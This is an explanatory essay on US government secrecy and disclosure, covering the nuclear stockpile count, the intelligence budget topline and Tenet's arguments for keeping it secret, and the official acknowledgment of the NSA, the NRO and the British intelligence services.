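If the fear is correct, the size of a stockpile reveals something about how its weapons are made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has announced that it owns 600 units of bomb metal, and now announces that it has 200 warheads. Division gives 3 units per warhead. But if 150 units are in a vault and the country didn't count 100 retired warheads, then 450 units are spread over 300 warheads, and the average is 1.5. Even that average may not match any actual warhead if the designs differ. Dividing the two published numbers therefore gives a reader little more than an upper limit on the average.

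The quality of the answer depends on the retired warheads and the spare metal, and in 2010 the government was still withholding the number of retired warheads. Nobody at the briefing gave this dependence as the reason for withholding it, although the Energy official said his department was still checking whether releasing the number would harm national security. In 2014 the government published the number, which was 2,500.

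When reporters asked at the briefing how the administration had overcome the intelligence agencies' objections, the defense official denied that there had been any resistance. He said that the agencies had started with broad questions and narrowed them over several rounds, until there was "a very, very high degree of confidence" that the release posed no proliferation risk. This is hard to reconcile with Sheridan and Pincus, whose government sources said that intelligence objections had kept the numbers out of the posture review. Both accounts could be partly true if the agencies objected at first and later agreed. The law required a finding of this kind. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Declassification Determination* (2010), an official from each department certified that the government could publish the figures "without undue risk to the common defense and security." They gave no analysis,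 so outsiders had to take the conclusion on trust.

Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, who announced the new policy at a United Nations conference that day, gave the more convincing answer that experts had already estimated the stockpile, according to The Daily Star's *US says it has 5,113 nukes in its arsenal*. The best-known estimate was 5,200. For years, anyone could have divided a plutonium total by the estimated number of warheads, and using 5,113 instead of 5,200 would change the result by less than 2 percent.

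### How close the outside estimates were

Private analysts had been counting American warheads for decades. After Tom Cochran and Bill Arkin published an estimate in 1984, alarmed officials called them in to ask where they had found the numbers, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Private sleuths pierced nuclear veil*. Kristensen and Robert Norris continued the work, and their estimates can now be compared with the official figures.

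| What they estimated | Outside estimate | Official figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, 2008 | 5,300 | 5,273 | 27 |
| Stockpile, 2009 | 5,200 | 5,113 | 87 |
| Stockpile, 2013 | 4,650 | 4,804 | 154 |
| Stockpile, 2023 | 3,708 | 3,748 | 40 |
| Retired warheads, 2023 | 1,336 | about 2,000 | about 660 |

The Federation of American Scientists has given two figures for how far its estimate was from the stockpile size disclosed in 2010. On the day of the release, Kristensen's *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* gave the difference as 87 warheads, comparing the official 5,113 with the 5,200 that he and Norris had estimated in February 2009. In 2019 the federation's *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* gave it as 13, and the federation repeated this in 2024. A difference of 13 implies an estimate of 5,100, presumably a newer one from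 shortly before the release, but neither post identifies it. The figure of 87 is better documented, but it slightly overstates the analysts' error because the stockpile shrank from 5,273 to 5,113 in the year to September 2009. If it shrank evenly, it held about 5,210 warheads in February, so the estimate was almost exact when they made it.

In 2004 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after the warheads, said the country would cut the 2001 stockpile "nearly in half" by 2012. In December 2007 the White House announced that the country had already met the goal and would cut another 15 percent. An analyst with a good estimate for 2001 could follow the secret total for years just by applying the published percentages.

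The number of retired warheads waiting to be dismantled was harder to estimate. It depends on how fast the Energy Department's plant in Texas takes warheads apart, which outsiders couldn't see. In late 2020 the federation thought the rate was 300 to 350 a year. The 2024 release put the 2023 total at 69, the lowest since 1994, and the queue turned out to be about 50 percent longer than the federation had estimated.

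### What an official figure adds

Steven Aftergood, who ran the federation's project on government secrecy, made the best argument for publishing the official total even if outsiders' estimates were within 2 or 3 percent of it. In *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile* (2019), he conceded that classifying the number is "partly a formality," but argued that while it is secret, officials cannot discuss it in public and nobody can effectively question them about it.

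In a 2008 letter to the *Boston Globe*, Thomas D'Agostino, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, described the stockpile as the smallest "since the Eisenhower administration" instead of giving a number. Kristensen pointed out that this could mean almost 20,000 warheads or fewer than 1,500, depending on whether D'Agostino was counting from the end of Eisenhower's presidency or the beginning. Around the same time, officials announced an "astounding 146 percent increase" in dismantlement for 2007. The yearly counts that the Pentagon released in 2010 show a 115 percent increase, from 253 warheads to 545. The officials may have been counting differently, but before 2010 reporters didn't have the counts they needed to question the claim.

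Official figures have embarrassed the governments that released them. In 2016 the Obama administration reported that the stockpile held 4,571 warheads in September 2015 and that it had dismantled only 109 that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified* recounts how Kristensen used these numbers to show that Obama had cut the stockpile less than any other president since the Cold War. He could have made the same argument from his own estimates, but the White House could have dismissed it as guesswork without releasing its own figure.

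### Releases and refusals after 2010

Clinton had promised in 2010 that "beginning today" the United States would make public the number of weapons in its stockpile. The officials who signed the determination had cleared only the figures up to 2009. Releasing the figure for each later year required a new decision by both departments, so either could block it.

Within about three years, the Pentagon had refused for the first time to release the current figure, telling the Federation of American Scientists that it was classified. The federation appealed, quoting what the defense official had said at the 2010 briefing, and in 2014 the government released the total for September 2013. The federation then proposed that the departments publish the number every year, but they declined in a letter of 30 December 2014. According to the federation's *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified*,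 they would consider releasing the figure for one past year at a time, and only on request. Disclosure, which Clinton had presented as national policy, therefore depended on a private group asking for it.

Aftergood filed the requests, which succeeded at first. In 2018 the Trump administration released the figure for September 2017, which was 3,822. In April 2019 the government refused to release the next one. The Defense Department had objected, though the Energy Department had not. The refusal letter gave no reason, but another official told Aftergood that the release hadn't made Russia more open, and that the Pentagon now wanted more openness from China too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size* describes a second refusal in 2020, also without reasons.

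The Biden administration reversed this in October 2021 and published the total for September 2020, which was 3,750 warheads, but then it stopped publishing as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* reports that observers expected Secretary of State Antony Blinken to announce the next total at a conference in August 2022. He instead gave a percentage reduction since 1967. The federation suspected that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the cause. In 2023 the departments refused to release the figures for 2021 and 2022. The second refusal came on 6 June, the same day an American ambassador had to use data from 2020 when addressing a special session on nuclear transparency in Geneva. The departments refused again in February 2024. In July 2024 the administration published the total for September 2023,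 which was 3,748, along with the totals for the two missing years.

No newer official figure seems to have appeared by the spring of 2026. Fakty's *Ядерна зброя США* (2026), a Ukrainian survey of the American arsenal from April, still gives the September 2023 total as the official one. Interfax's *Ядерный арсенал США на февраль 2026 года оценили в 3,7 тыс. боеголовок* (2026), a Russian agency report from March, uses the federation's estimate of about 3,700 for February 2026 and gives no dismantlement count later than 2023's. Estimating may also become harder because New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each and required the two countries to exchange data about them.

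These reversals don't match changes in what the number could reveal. The stockpile fell only from 3,822 to 3,748 warheads between 2017 and 2023, while the government released the number, refused twice to release it, released it, refused for more than two years and then released it again. The official who explained the 2019 refusal to Aftergood talked only about Russia and China. The federation's guesses that year included that secrecy hardliners had got their way, that the administration opposed anything Obama had created, and that it was secretly adding warheads, though the federation doubted this last one.

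### Whether other countries followed

Officials in 1994 hoped that their partial release would encourage other nuclear states to publish similar figures. The defense official in 2010 called that year's release "a model" that he hoped others would follow, and mentioned China and Russia. Kristensen predicted that the release would put "significant pressure" on the other nuclear states. An editorial in The Washington Times (2010) doubted that "neighborhood bullies" would copy it.

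The editorial was right about the rivals. In 2019, the federation found that Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had still not disclosed the size of their arsenals. China is the most telling case because American officials had singled it out in 2010 as the least transparent country. In 2004, its foreign ministry had described its arsenal as the smallest of any nuclear-weapon state. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China now has about 600 warheads and is producing more.

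Britain and France were publishing ceilings on their warhead numbers before 2010. Britain declared in 1998 that it had fewer than 200 operationally available warheads and in 2007 that it would go below 160, and France declared in 2008 that it would have fewer than 300. The federation credits both with following the American example after 2010 by giving more information, but at most the American release encouraged them to add to what they already published.

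Britain also decided in 2021 to stop publishing some of its figures, and on 2 March 2026 France decided to publish none. The federation had warned in 2019 that the American refusal would force both countries to reconsider their own openness. Britain's decision fits that warning, since it came after two American refusals. France's came when the latest American total was more than two years old. The timing doesn't prove that either government was following Washington. Both also faced a more threatening Russia, which a government that thinks secrecy protects it would see as reason enough to disclose less.

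Those who believe that US disclosure puts pressure on other states could argue that those states would have been more secretive without the American figures. This argument can apply only to the allies, because Russia and China were already withholding everything. Aftergood and his colleagues put more weight on a different reason for publishing, that citizens need the number to judge how their own government manages the arsenal, whatever Moscow does. The administration had emphasized the pressure on other states, so when Russia and China failed to respond, the Pentagon could treat the experiment as over. It was free to do so because the law requires the government to publish the total intelligence budget but not the size of the stockpile.

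## The total of the US intelligence budget

A 2007 law requires the government to publish its total intelligence budget. In the previous sixty years, officials had released the total for only two years, 1997 and 1998, and the director of the CIA had sworn to a court that releasing the total for a third year would damage national security. The government has published a total every year since 2007, so his predictions can be compared with what followed.

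### Money hidden in other budgets

When President Truman set up a small intelligence group in 1946, the State, War and Navy departments were supposed to pay for it out of their own budgets. The CIA replaced the group a year later, and the CIA Act of 1949 let the agency receive money Congress had voted for other departments. Representative Carl Vinson told the House that there was no other way to conceal what an efficient intelligence service cost. The Congressional Research Service's 2007 study *Intelligence Spending* describes how most of the money ended up in the Defense Department's budget under headings that did not identify it. This made the published defense budget look larger than it was.

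The Constitution seems to forbid keeping this total secret, because it requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public money "from time to time." George Mason had proposed a yearly account, but James Madison preferred "from time to time" because he thought Congress would get into the habit of publishing nothing if the rule demanded too much. Mason later complained that officials could use the phrase to hide spending forever. He accepted secrecy for military operations and foreign negotiations, but not for the money spent on them.

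William Richardson, a taxpayer, sued under the clause, objecting that the CIA could account for its spending "solely on the certificate of the Director," as the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States et al. v. Richardson* (1974) puts it. The justices ruled that he had no standing, the legal right to bring a case, because he had suffered no particular injury of his own, so they never decided what the clause requires. They acknowledged that if Richardson could not sue, perhaps nobody could, and took this as support for leaving the matter to Congress. In 1980 an appeals court went further in *Halperin v. CIA*, concluding from the debates of the 1780s that the clause was meant to allow secret spending on military operations and foreign negotiations.

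The historical case for secrecy is weaker for a budget's total, or topline, than for individual payments. In 1790 Congress created a fund for agents abroad and let the president conceal who received the money, but the law stated the size of the fund.

The courts had left the choice to Congress, which repeatedly kept the total secret. In 1977 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted by a margin of one to recommend releasing a total, but the full Senate never acted on the recommendation. Every year from 1993 to 1997, the House voted down proposals to publish the total.

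### Two releases and a refusal

In 1996 a commission created by Congress recommended publishing the total the president requested for intelligence each year and the total Congress appropriated. President Clinton authorized Congress to release the appropriated total, but Congress didn't.

Steven Aftergood sued the CIA under the Freedom of Information Act in May 1997 to obtain the total US intelligence budget. That October the CIA gave him the figure in a one-sentence legal filing, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). Congress had appropriated $26.6 billion for fiscal year 1997 (October 1996 to September 1997). George Tenet, the CIA's director, said the administration would "draw a firm line at the top line" and release nothing beneath it. In the CIA's *DCI Statement on FY97 Intelligence Budget*, he added that he would release later totals only after checking whether they could cause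 harm by revealing trends.

In March 1998 Tenet released the total for that year, $26.7 billion. He later explained that it had risen by less than 0.4 percent, and that no one could combine it with press reports to work out the cost of a particular program.

Tenet then refused to release the request or the appropriation for 1999, and Aftergood sued again. In October 1998 Congress had passed an emergency spending law that reportedly included a lot of extra money for intelligence, and some observers suspected that Tenet didn't want the increase to show. If he was releasing totals only when they had barely changed, his refusal suggested that this one had changed a lot.

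### Tenet's argument, step by step

The public version of the CIA's case is in a sworn statement of 6 April 1999 by Tenet, in *Declaration of George J. Tenet*. He also gave the judge a classified version. The public argument has six steps:

1. A change in the total reveals an official judgment. If the president requests more than Congress appropriated the year before, he thinks the existing programs are insufficient. If he requests less, he thinks they are more than adequate. A change from one appropriation to the next reveals the judgment of Congress in the same way.
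2. Foreign governments know at least as much about American intelligence spending as Congress and the press have disclosed, and they may know more from spies.
3. An official total gives their analysts a benchmark for checking everything else they have collected. It can do damage even if it doesn't complete the picture.
4. Anyone who has both the request and the appropriation can subtract one from the other and learn exactly how much Congress added or cut. Since the press often reports which programs are under debate, analysts could connect that sum to a program.
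5. The government can hide intelligence money in only so many places. An analyst could add up the suspicious lines in the published budget and compare the result with the official total. Each new total would improve the test, until the analyst knew where the money was.
6. Rivals who learned American priorities would change their own efforts to frustrate them. They could also reassign the people who had been trying to work out the total.

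The weakest step in the argument for secrecy is the first, that a change in the total would reveal a new program. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to DCI Tenet* pointed out that the total covers many hundreds of programs, so officials could cut 99 out of 100 and expand the last one without changing the total. Inflation also changes the total, as does moving a military program into or out of the intelligence budget. Admiral Stansfield Turner, then the CIA's director, testified in 1977 that the secret totals of the previous decade contained no "conspicuous bumps." In 1991 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that publishing the totals since then would have revealed no secrets. A future program could still be expensive enough to stand out, as defenders of secrecy thought the first spy satellites might have done.

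The fourth step, which combines differencing with press reports, can work. If the president requests $30.0 billion, Congress appropriates $30.4 billion, and the only change is a satellite that newspapers have identified, then the satellite costs $0.4 billion. But if Congress has altered fifty programs, the difference is only the net result of all the changes. This step is also an argument against publishing both figures, but Tenet could have released one without enabling the subtraction.

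The fifth step is stronger than it looks. Suppose an analyst suspects that 20 lines in the published budget may contain intelligence money. There are about a million ways to choose some of the 20. A total rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion might fit several thousand of these combinations. A second year's total might reduce them to a few hundred, and a few more years' totals perhaps to one. This works only if intelligence money fills whole lines and stays in the same ones, so officials could defeat it by moving the money around. Tenet attached an example of such a reconstruction by John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, which was suing Tenet.

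The federation called this step circular, arguing that the government needed hiding places only to keep the total secret. That is partly true, but an analyst who found the hiding places might also learn how much the CIA alone received, which Tenet would still have wanted to protect after releasing the total.

Judge Thomas Hogan ruled for the CIA on 12 November 1999. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* said that the law did not require certainty or "a showing of harm," and that he had to defer to Tenet's judgment that releasing a third consecutive total would give adversaries "too much trend information." The federation had argued that, on Tenet's reasoning, the two earlier releases must have damaged national security, but Hogan treated them as evidence of Tenet's care. The Washington Post's *Cloak Over the CIA Budget* (1999) called the total "something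 of an open secret."

Aftergood later requested the total for 2002 alone. Nobody could have used it to calculate a yearly change, because the totals for the years before and after were secret. But Tenet told a federal court in April 2003 that disclosure would cause "serious damage," according to the History News Network, so the refusals can't have depended on the trend argument. *Pentagon Releases Intel Budget* (2004) reports that the CIA was still withholding budget figures from fifty years earlier, while the Pentagon openly requested about $4.1 billion for intelligence research and development.

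### Disclosure by law

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended that the government publish the total budget for national intelligence and the amount for each agency. The Senate's intelligence reform bill that year required publication of the total, and the Senate defeated an attempt to remove the requirement, but the final law left it out. In 2007 Congress required the government to publish the total, but not the agency amounts, in section 601 of the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act.

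Section 601, now part of the U.S. Code's *Availability to public of certain intelligence funding information*, covers the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA, the National Security Agency, the spy satellites and other work that mainly serves national leaders. The director of national intelligence must disclose how much Congress appropriated for the program within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. Since fiscal 2009 the president has been able to waive or postpone this, but only by sending the two congressional intelligence committees an unclassified statement that disclosure would damage national security. The reasons can stay classified. A later law also requires disclosure of the amount the president requests, which the government first published in February 2011.

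Under section 601, the intelligence total comes out unless the president formally objects, whereas a new warhead total comes out only if two departments agree to release it. *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists an appropriation for every year from 2006 to 2025, covering releases under four presidents. In the worst lapse in recent years, which seems trivial, *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) came out on 31 October, one day after the deadline.

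The Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, has a separate total. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no statute requires the Pentagon to publish it, but the Pentagon has released the appropriations back to 2007 and has published its requests since February 2012. A future defense secretary could stop publishing these figures without sending anyone a statement, as the Pentagon did with the warhead count.

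The latest totals, in billions of dollars, are:

| Fiscal year | National, requested | National, appropriated | Military, requested | Military, appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| 2026 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| 2027 | 81.9 | not yet published | 50.0 | not yet published |

The 2026 appropriations figures were published on 30 October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reports the national figure, and its *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* reports the military one. Together they total $109.0 billion, the highest since the series began in 2007, before adjusting for inflation.

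### Two requests for $81.9 billion

The government requested exactly the same amount for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, according to *DNI Releases FY 2026 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2025) and *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). A reader who accepted Tenet's first step might conclude that the administration thought its programs were just adequate.

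Tenet compared a request with the previous year's appropriation. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for 2026, so the 2027 request of $81.9 billion is an increase of $3.8 billion, or nearly 5 percent, which by his reasoning means that officials consider the programs insufficient. The 2026 request was also $81.9 billion, so the 2027 request is smaller after inflation. At 3 percent inflation, the administration would have needed about $84.4 billion to match the 2026 request. The 2027 request is therefore an increase, a cut or no change, depending on the comparison, and each implies something different about what officials think of their programs.

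The military intelligence request rose by $16.4 billion, or 49 percent, to $50.0 billion. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, explained the amount only as "aligned to strategic priorities" of its secretary. The administration may be expanding military intelligence, or it may have moved programs from the national budget to the military one. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2007 that such transfers could change the totals without any change in the work. The increase may also be part of a general rise in defense spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the 2027 request for that bill at about $1.07 trillion and criticizes the 2026 request for holding ordinary defense spending below inflation.

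The administration requested $131.9 billion for intelligence in 2027, up from $115.5 billion, with all of the increase in the military part of the budget. Because the totals are public, citizens can ask why, and foreign governments can also start looking for the reason.

### Whether the totals did harm

Nearly two decades of published totals are an imperfect test of Tenet's predictions, because any damage could have remained secret. A foreign intelligence service that changed its plans because the American total had risen would not announce it, and American officials who found out would probably classify what they knew.

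The actions of officials with access to classified evidence are more informative. A president who saw serious damage from publication could have kept the next total secret by sending a statement to two committees, yet there is a published appropriation for every year. The Pentagon has no legal duty to release the military total, but it released the 2026 figure after determining that this would not jeopardize any classified activities (Newsroom America, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026). Officials may also publish out of habit or to avoid a fight with Congress. Their conduct is still good evidence that they know of no serious harm, but it can't rule out small or undetected harms.

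The government has also stopped applying Tenet's standard. He justified releasing the 1998 total partly on the grounds that it had changed by less than 0.4 percent. The appropriation for national intelligence changed 20 times between 2006 and 2026, and only the change in 2015 was that small. In 2008 it rose by 9 percent, and in 2013 automatic spending cuts helped reduce it by about as much. If changes of this size helped rivals much, officials would probably have become more reluctant to publish the totals.

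### What the total changed in oversight

Senator William Proxmire, who supported disclosure, argued that "you can only criticize when you know what you are talking about." The public now knows that combined intelligence spending fell from $80.1 billion in 2010 to $66.8 billion in 2015 and then rose by more than 60 percent. It also knows that in 2022, 2023 and 2024 Congress gave the national program between $3.4 billion and $4.6 billion more than the president requested. Citizens could not have made this comparison before 2011, because the requests were secret.

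The totals do not show what Congress bought with the extra money. For 2013, ODNI's table has a single figure for the national request, $52.6 billion. In August 2013, The Washington Post published parts of the classified request, which it had obtained from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. The published parts gave separate sums for the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies, and described the work the money would fund.

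Members of Congress already had access to this kind of detail. The Senate Intelligence Committee explains in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that the amounts are in a classified annex, which has the force of law and which any senator may read. The published total therefore mainly helps voters, who otherwise have to rely on representatives who have seen the annex but can't discuss it.

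In the 1990s, many people on both sides of the debate expected publication to create public pressure for cuts. But combined spending has grown by 72 percent since 2007, without adjusting for inflation. The attacks of 2001 had already ended most of the enthusiasm for cutting intelligence, so this growth does not show that publishing the total had no effect.

James Woolsey, who served two directors before Tenet, made a different prediction in 1993. He said that a single number "communicates really nothing until one knows what goes into the number," so a public debate about the total would force officials to reveal the details. He was nearly right about how little the total reveals, but his prediction was wrong. In April 2026 ODNI again announced that it would disclose only the total and a few unclassified accounts.

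Critics who want agency totals agree with Woolsey that one number is too little information, and conclude that the government should publish more numbers. The 9/11 Commission wanted Congress to defend in public how it divided the money among types of intelligence work. A 2007 Senate bill would have required the director of national intelligence to study whether to publish a total for each of the 16 agencies. In 2019 Congress passed a provision on "increased transparency" about counterterrorism spending, according to a note in the U.S. Code. ODNI's table still has no figures for individual agencies or for counterterrorism.

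Publishing each agency's total would let the public argue about priorities, such as whether the country spends too much on satellites and too little on human spies. It would also make it easier to question why an agency needs more money when it still has unspent money, as the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, did in the 1990s.

But the evidence that toplines are safe may not apply to agency totals. The national total is hard to interpret partly because it covers hundreds of programs. If an agency buys a few very expensive satellites, a sudden increase in its budget could reveal a new one, which is what Tenet feared the overall total would do. The government could reduce this risk by publishing agency totals several years late, or only for agencies with many programs of similar size.

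## Admitting that a secret agency exists

For three decades, the hidden intelligence budget funded the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites, without the government officially acknowledging that the agency existed. Even its name was secret until 1992. Admitting that such an agency exists is the smallest disclosure a government can make about it, since the admission reveals no figures. Officials still resisted it for years, largely because they feared it would force them to disclose more.

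### The National Security Agency

The U.S. government acknowledged the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, only gradually. President Truman created it in 1952 with a classified memorandum. By 1957 the government's public manual of its departments listed the agency, but described it too vaguely to reveal what it did. A 1959 law named the agency openly, but also provided that no law should require it to disclose its organization, its activities, or the names, pay and number of its staff.

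In 1960 two NSA cryptologists, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, defected and described the agency's work at a press conference in Moscow. Americans heard little about the agency from their own government until 1975, when a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated abuses by the intelligence agencies. That October, General Lew Allen became the first NSA director to testify in public. He said that between 1967 and 1973 the agency had searched intercepted messages for the names of about 1,650 Americans. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required a special court to approve much of the intelligence wiretapping inside the United States.

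The agency's name had been public for about eighteen years when Allen testified, but the name alone had given citizens very little to argue about. The watch lists became public because a committee had a scandal to investigate and the power to demand documents.

### Hiding an office that had been in the phone book

Jeffrey Richelson (2008), in *Out of the Black*, a collection of declassified memoranda, recounts that President Eisenhower insisted on keeping the existence of the Air Force's satellite reconnaissance program unclassified. The Pentagon's April 1961 telephone directory had a subheading for "Satellite Reconnaissance." President Kennedy reversed this policy. The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and he worried that its leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites too if Washington admitted spying with them. In September 1961 the Pentagon and the CIA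 combined their satellite work in the NRO. A 1963 memorandum classified the office's name as Secret and the existence of its program as Top Secret.

The name of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) appeared in the *New York Times* in 1971. In 1973 a congressional committee printed it in a report without realizing that it was classified, and the *Washington Post* followed with a long article. Pentagon spokesmen then began to confirm, when asked, that the office existed. In 1980 a consultant, Abraham Wagner, sent the NRO a paper on ways to declassify its existence. The office's deputy director apparently circled a sentence saying that spokesmen would confirm it, and afterwards they stopped doing so.

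Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director under President Carter, concluded that the office's name did not meet the test for classification, but he left the CIA before he could release it. In a 1991 *Foreign Affairs* article, he had to call the office the "Satellite Reconnaissance Agency."

### The case for silence and the case against it

Officials had already debated the question in 1974. The National Reconnaissance Office's *USIB Meeting on NRO Security Posture* (1974) contains a review by a committee of NRO and CIA officials and an account of the meeting where the heads of the intelligence agencies discussed it. The reviewers considered seven levels of disclosure, from complete silence to opening the whole program to anyone with an ordinary security clearance.

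The reviewers thought foreign reactions were the most serious potential problem. Most governments knew that American satellites photographed their territory, but as long as Washington said nothing, none of them had to protest. An open admission might force them to. Brazil had already proposed a treaty to regulate observation from space, and the reviewers feared a United Nations ban on photographing a country without its consent. Friendly countries might also withdraw the use of bases.

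Another fear was that each admission would bring demands for the next. The reviewers said that only "nefarious groups such as the Mafia" had publicly known names and leaders but no other public information. If the NRO's name came out, reporters would ask about its staff, then its budget, then its contractors. Anyone who learned that Eastman Kodak was a contractor could guess that the satellites took photographs. General Allen told the meeting that admitting to photographic satellites would lead to questions about the ones that intercepted signals. The reviewers also noted that if officials declassified every leak that was true, reporters and spies could use the declassifications to tell which leaks were accurate. This is a good argument against confirming leaks one at a time, but a weaker one against a single announcement with a fixed limit.

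But guarding what the reviewers called "non-secrets" also did harm. An official who refuses to discuss something that is in the newspapers makes people doubt that his other secrets matter. William Colby, the CIA's director, wanted to admit that the satellites existed, and added that government witnesses questioned about arms control had to break the rules or look evasive. James Plummer, director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), was willing to admit the office's name but not the satellites, which was odd because the name contained the word "reconnaissance." By the next spring, the Defense Department was more firmly opposed to admitting the satellites. The outline attached to the NRO's *"Fact Of" Paper* (1975) rated the gains from doing so as slight and short-term, and the losses as likely and long-term.

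President Carter tested these predictions on 1 October 1978, when he acknowledged in a speech that the United States operated photographic reconnaissance satellites. He wanted to persuade voters that the country could catch Soviet cheating on an arms treaty. *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) includes a State Department assessment from two weeks later, which found that the feared reactions had not materialized. But a memorandum to the CIA's director that November noted that the speech had not relieved public worry about the treaty. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) remained secret. Its staff guidance, *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978), issued three days before the speech, warned that the office was "still not officially admissible."

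Shortly before the government acknowledged the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) in September 1992, Congress made its first cut to the office's budget of more than $5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Spy-in-the-Sky Agency Disclosed* (1992). Intelligence officials feared more cuts if nobody could defend the NRO by name in an open hearing. NRO director Martin Faga, a review panel and the Senate Intelligence Committee all favored disclosure. On 18 September the Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992) named the office's three top officials and gave its mission, an address and a telephone number. It ended with the sentence "No other information relating to the National Reconnaissance Office was declassified." Faga told his staff to keep hiding that they worked there.

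### The headquarters and the unspent billions

On 8 August 1994, after President Clinton declassified the project, senators announced that the NRO had nearly finished a headquarters in the Virginia suburbs of Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Huge Spy Office Sneaks Up on Senators* (1994) put the cost of its four towers, with a million square feet of space, at $310 million. The defense contractor Rockwell had served as the cover. Leon Panetta, who had run the White House budget office, had not known that the government owned the towers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Kept in Dark on $310-Million Spy Office*. The Virginian-Pilot's *Spy-Agency Building's Cost Outrages Senators* put the cost at $350 million and reported that about 3,000 people would work there. By either estimate, the building cost more than $100,000 per worker.

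Senators Dennis DeConcini and John Warner, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the agencies of concealing the full cost. They proposed capping the project at $310 million and withholding $50 million of other NRO money until the administration had reviewed it, according to the record of that week's debate, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994). Members of the House Intelligence Committee sided with the agencies. Larry Combest, its senior Republican, called the charges of deception "absolutely erroneous" and told his accusers to do their homework, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

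The Federation of American Scientists' *Get Smarter* described the affair as a textbook case of unnecessary secrecy blocking oversight. That is partly fair, because the cover story misled even the White House, but the House members' reply suggests that senators who had not read what they received were also partly at fault. The 1992 announcement also seems unlikely to have exposed the building, which stayed secret for almost two more years. The senators had clearances and could have uncovered it without any announcement, but the announcement allowed them to name the agency at a news conference, hold a public hearing and debate its money on the Senate floor.

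Their questions about the building led to the discovery that the NRO had accumulated a reserve of unspent money, which one Senate aide called a "pot of gold" (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Early reports put it at about $1 billion. By the time of Aviation Week's *Depletion of NRO's budget may have gone too far, Kaminski says*, the figure was $3.8 billion, or about three-quarters of a year's spending if the budget was still near $5 billion. Congress cut the office's funds, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief later complained that the cuts may have gone too far. In February 1996 Senator Arlen Specter publicly asked the CIA's director whether any NRO managers would be fired. Days later the government removed the office's director and his deputy, Jimmie Hill (Los Angeles Times, 1996). Hill was one of the three officials the 1992 announcement had named.

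The 1974 reviewers had predicted much of this and counted more audits, inspections and questions from Congress among the disadvantages of disclosure.

### Avowal by statute in Britain

For most of the twentieth century, British governments would not discuss their secret services, although their existence was widely known. MI5, the domestic security service, worked under a short directive that the home secretary had issued in 1952 and that had no legal force. This became a problem when two civil liberties campaigners, Patricia Hewitt and Harriet Harman, complained to the European human rights authorities that MI5 had kept files on them. European human rights law required a legal basis for such interference with private life, which the directive did not provide.

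The Security Service Act 1989 defined MI5's functions, allowed ministers to issue it warrants to enter property, and set up a tribunal for complaints. In May 1992, four months before the NRO announcement, Prime Minister John Major confirmed in Parliament that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, existed. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 then gave MI6 and GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, a similar legal basis. It also created a committee of parliamentarians to examine the three services' spending, administration and policy. The committee was weaker than its American equivalents because it reported to the prime minister, who could remove passages before Parliament saw them.

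Acknowledging an agency by statute has two advantages over doing so in a press release. First, an agency with no legal existence cannot easily hold warrants or answer to a tribunal, so the statutes gave the services a legal status they needed as well as exposing them to oversight. Second, a statute is harder to take back. Pentagon spokesmen could stop confirming the NRO's existence in the 1980s without telling anyone, but a British government that wanted to disown MI5 would have to ask Parliament to repeal an act.

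### Neither confirm nor deny

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, and an agency has to answer even when the request is about something the government will not admit. If the agency said it had no records when it had none, and said its records were secret when it had some, its refusals would confirm that the records exist. To avoid this, it has to answer in both cases that it can neither confirm nor deny that the records exist.

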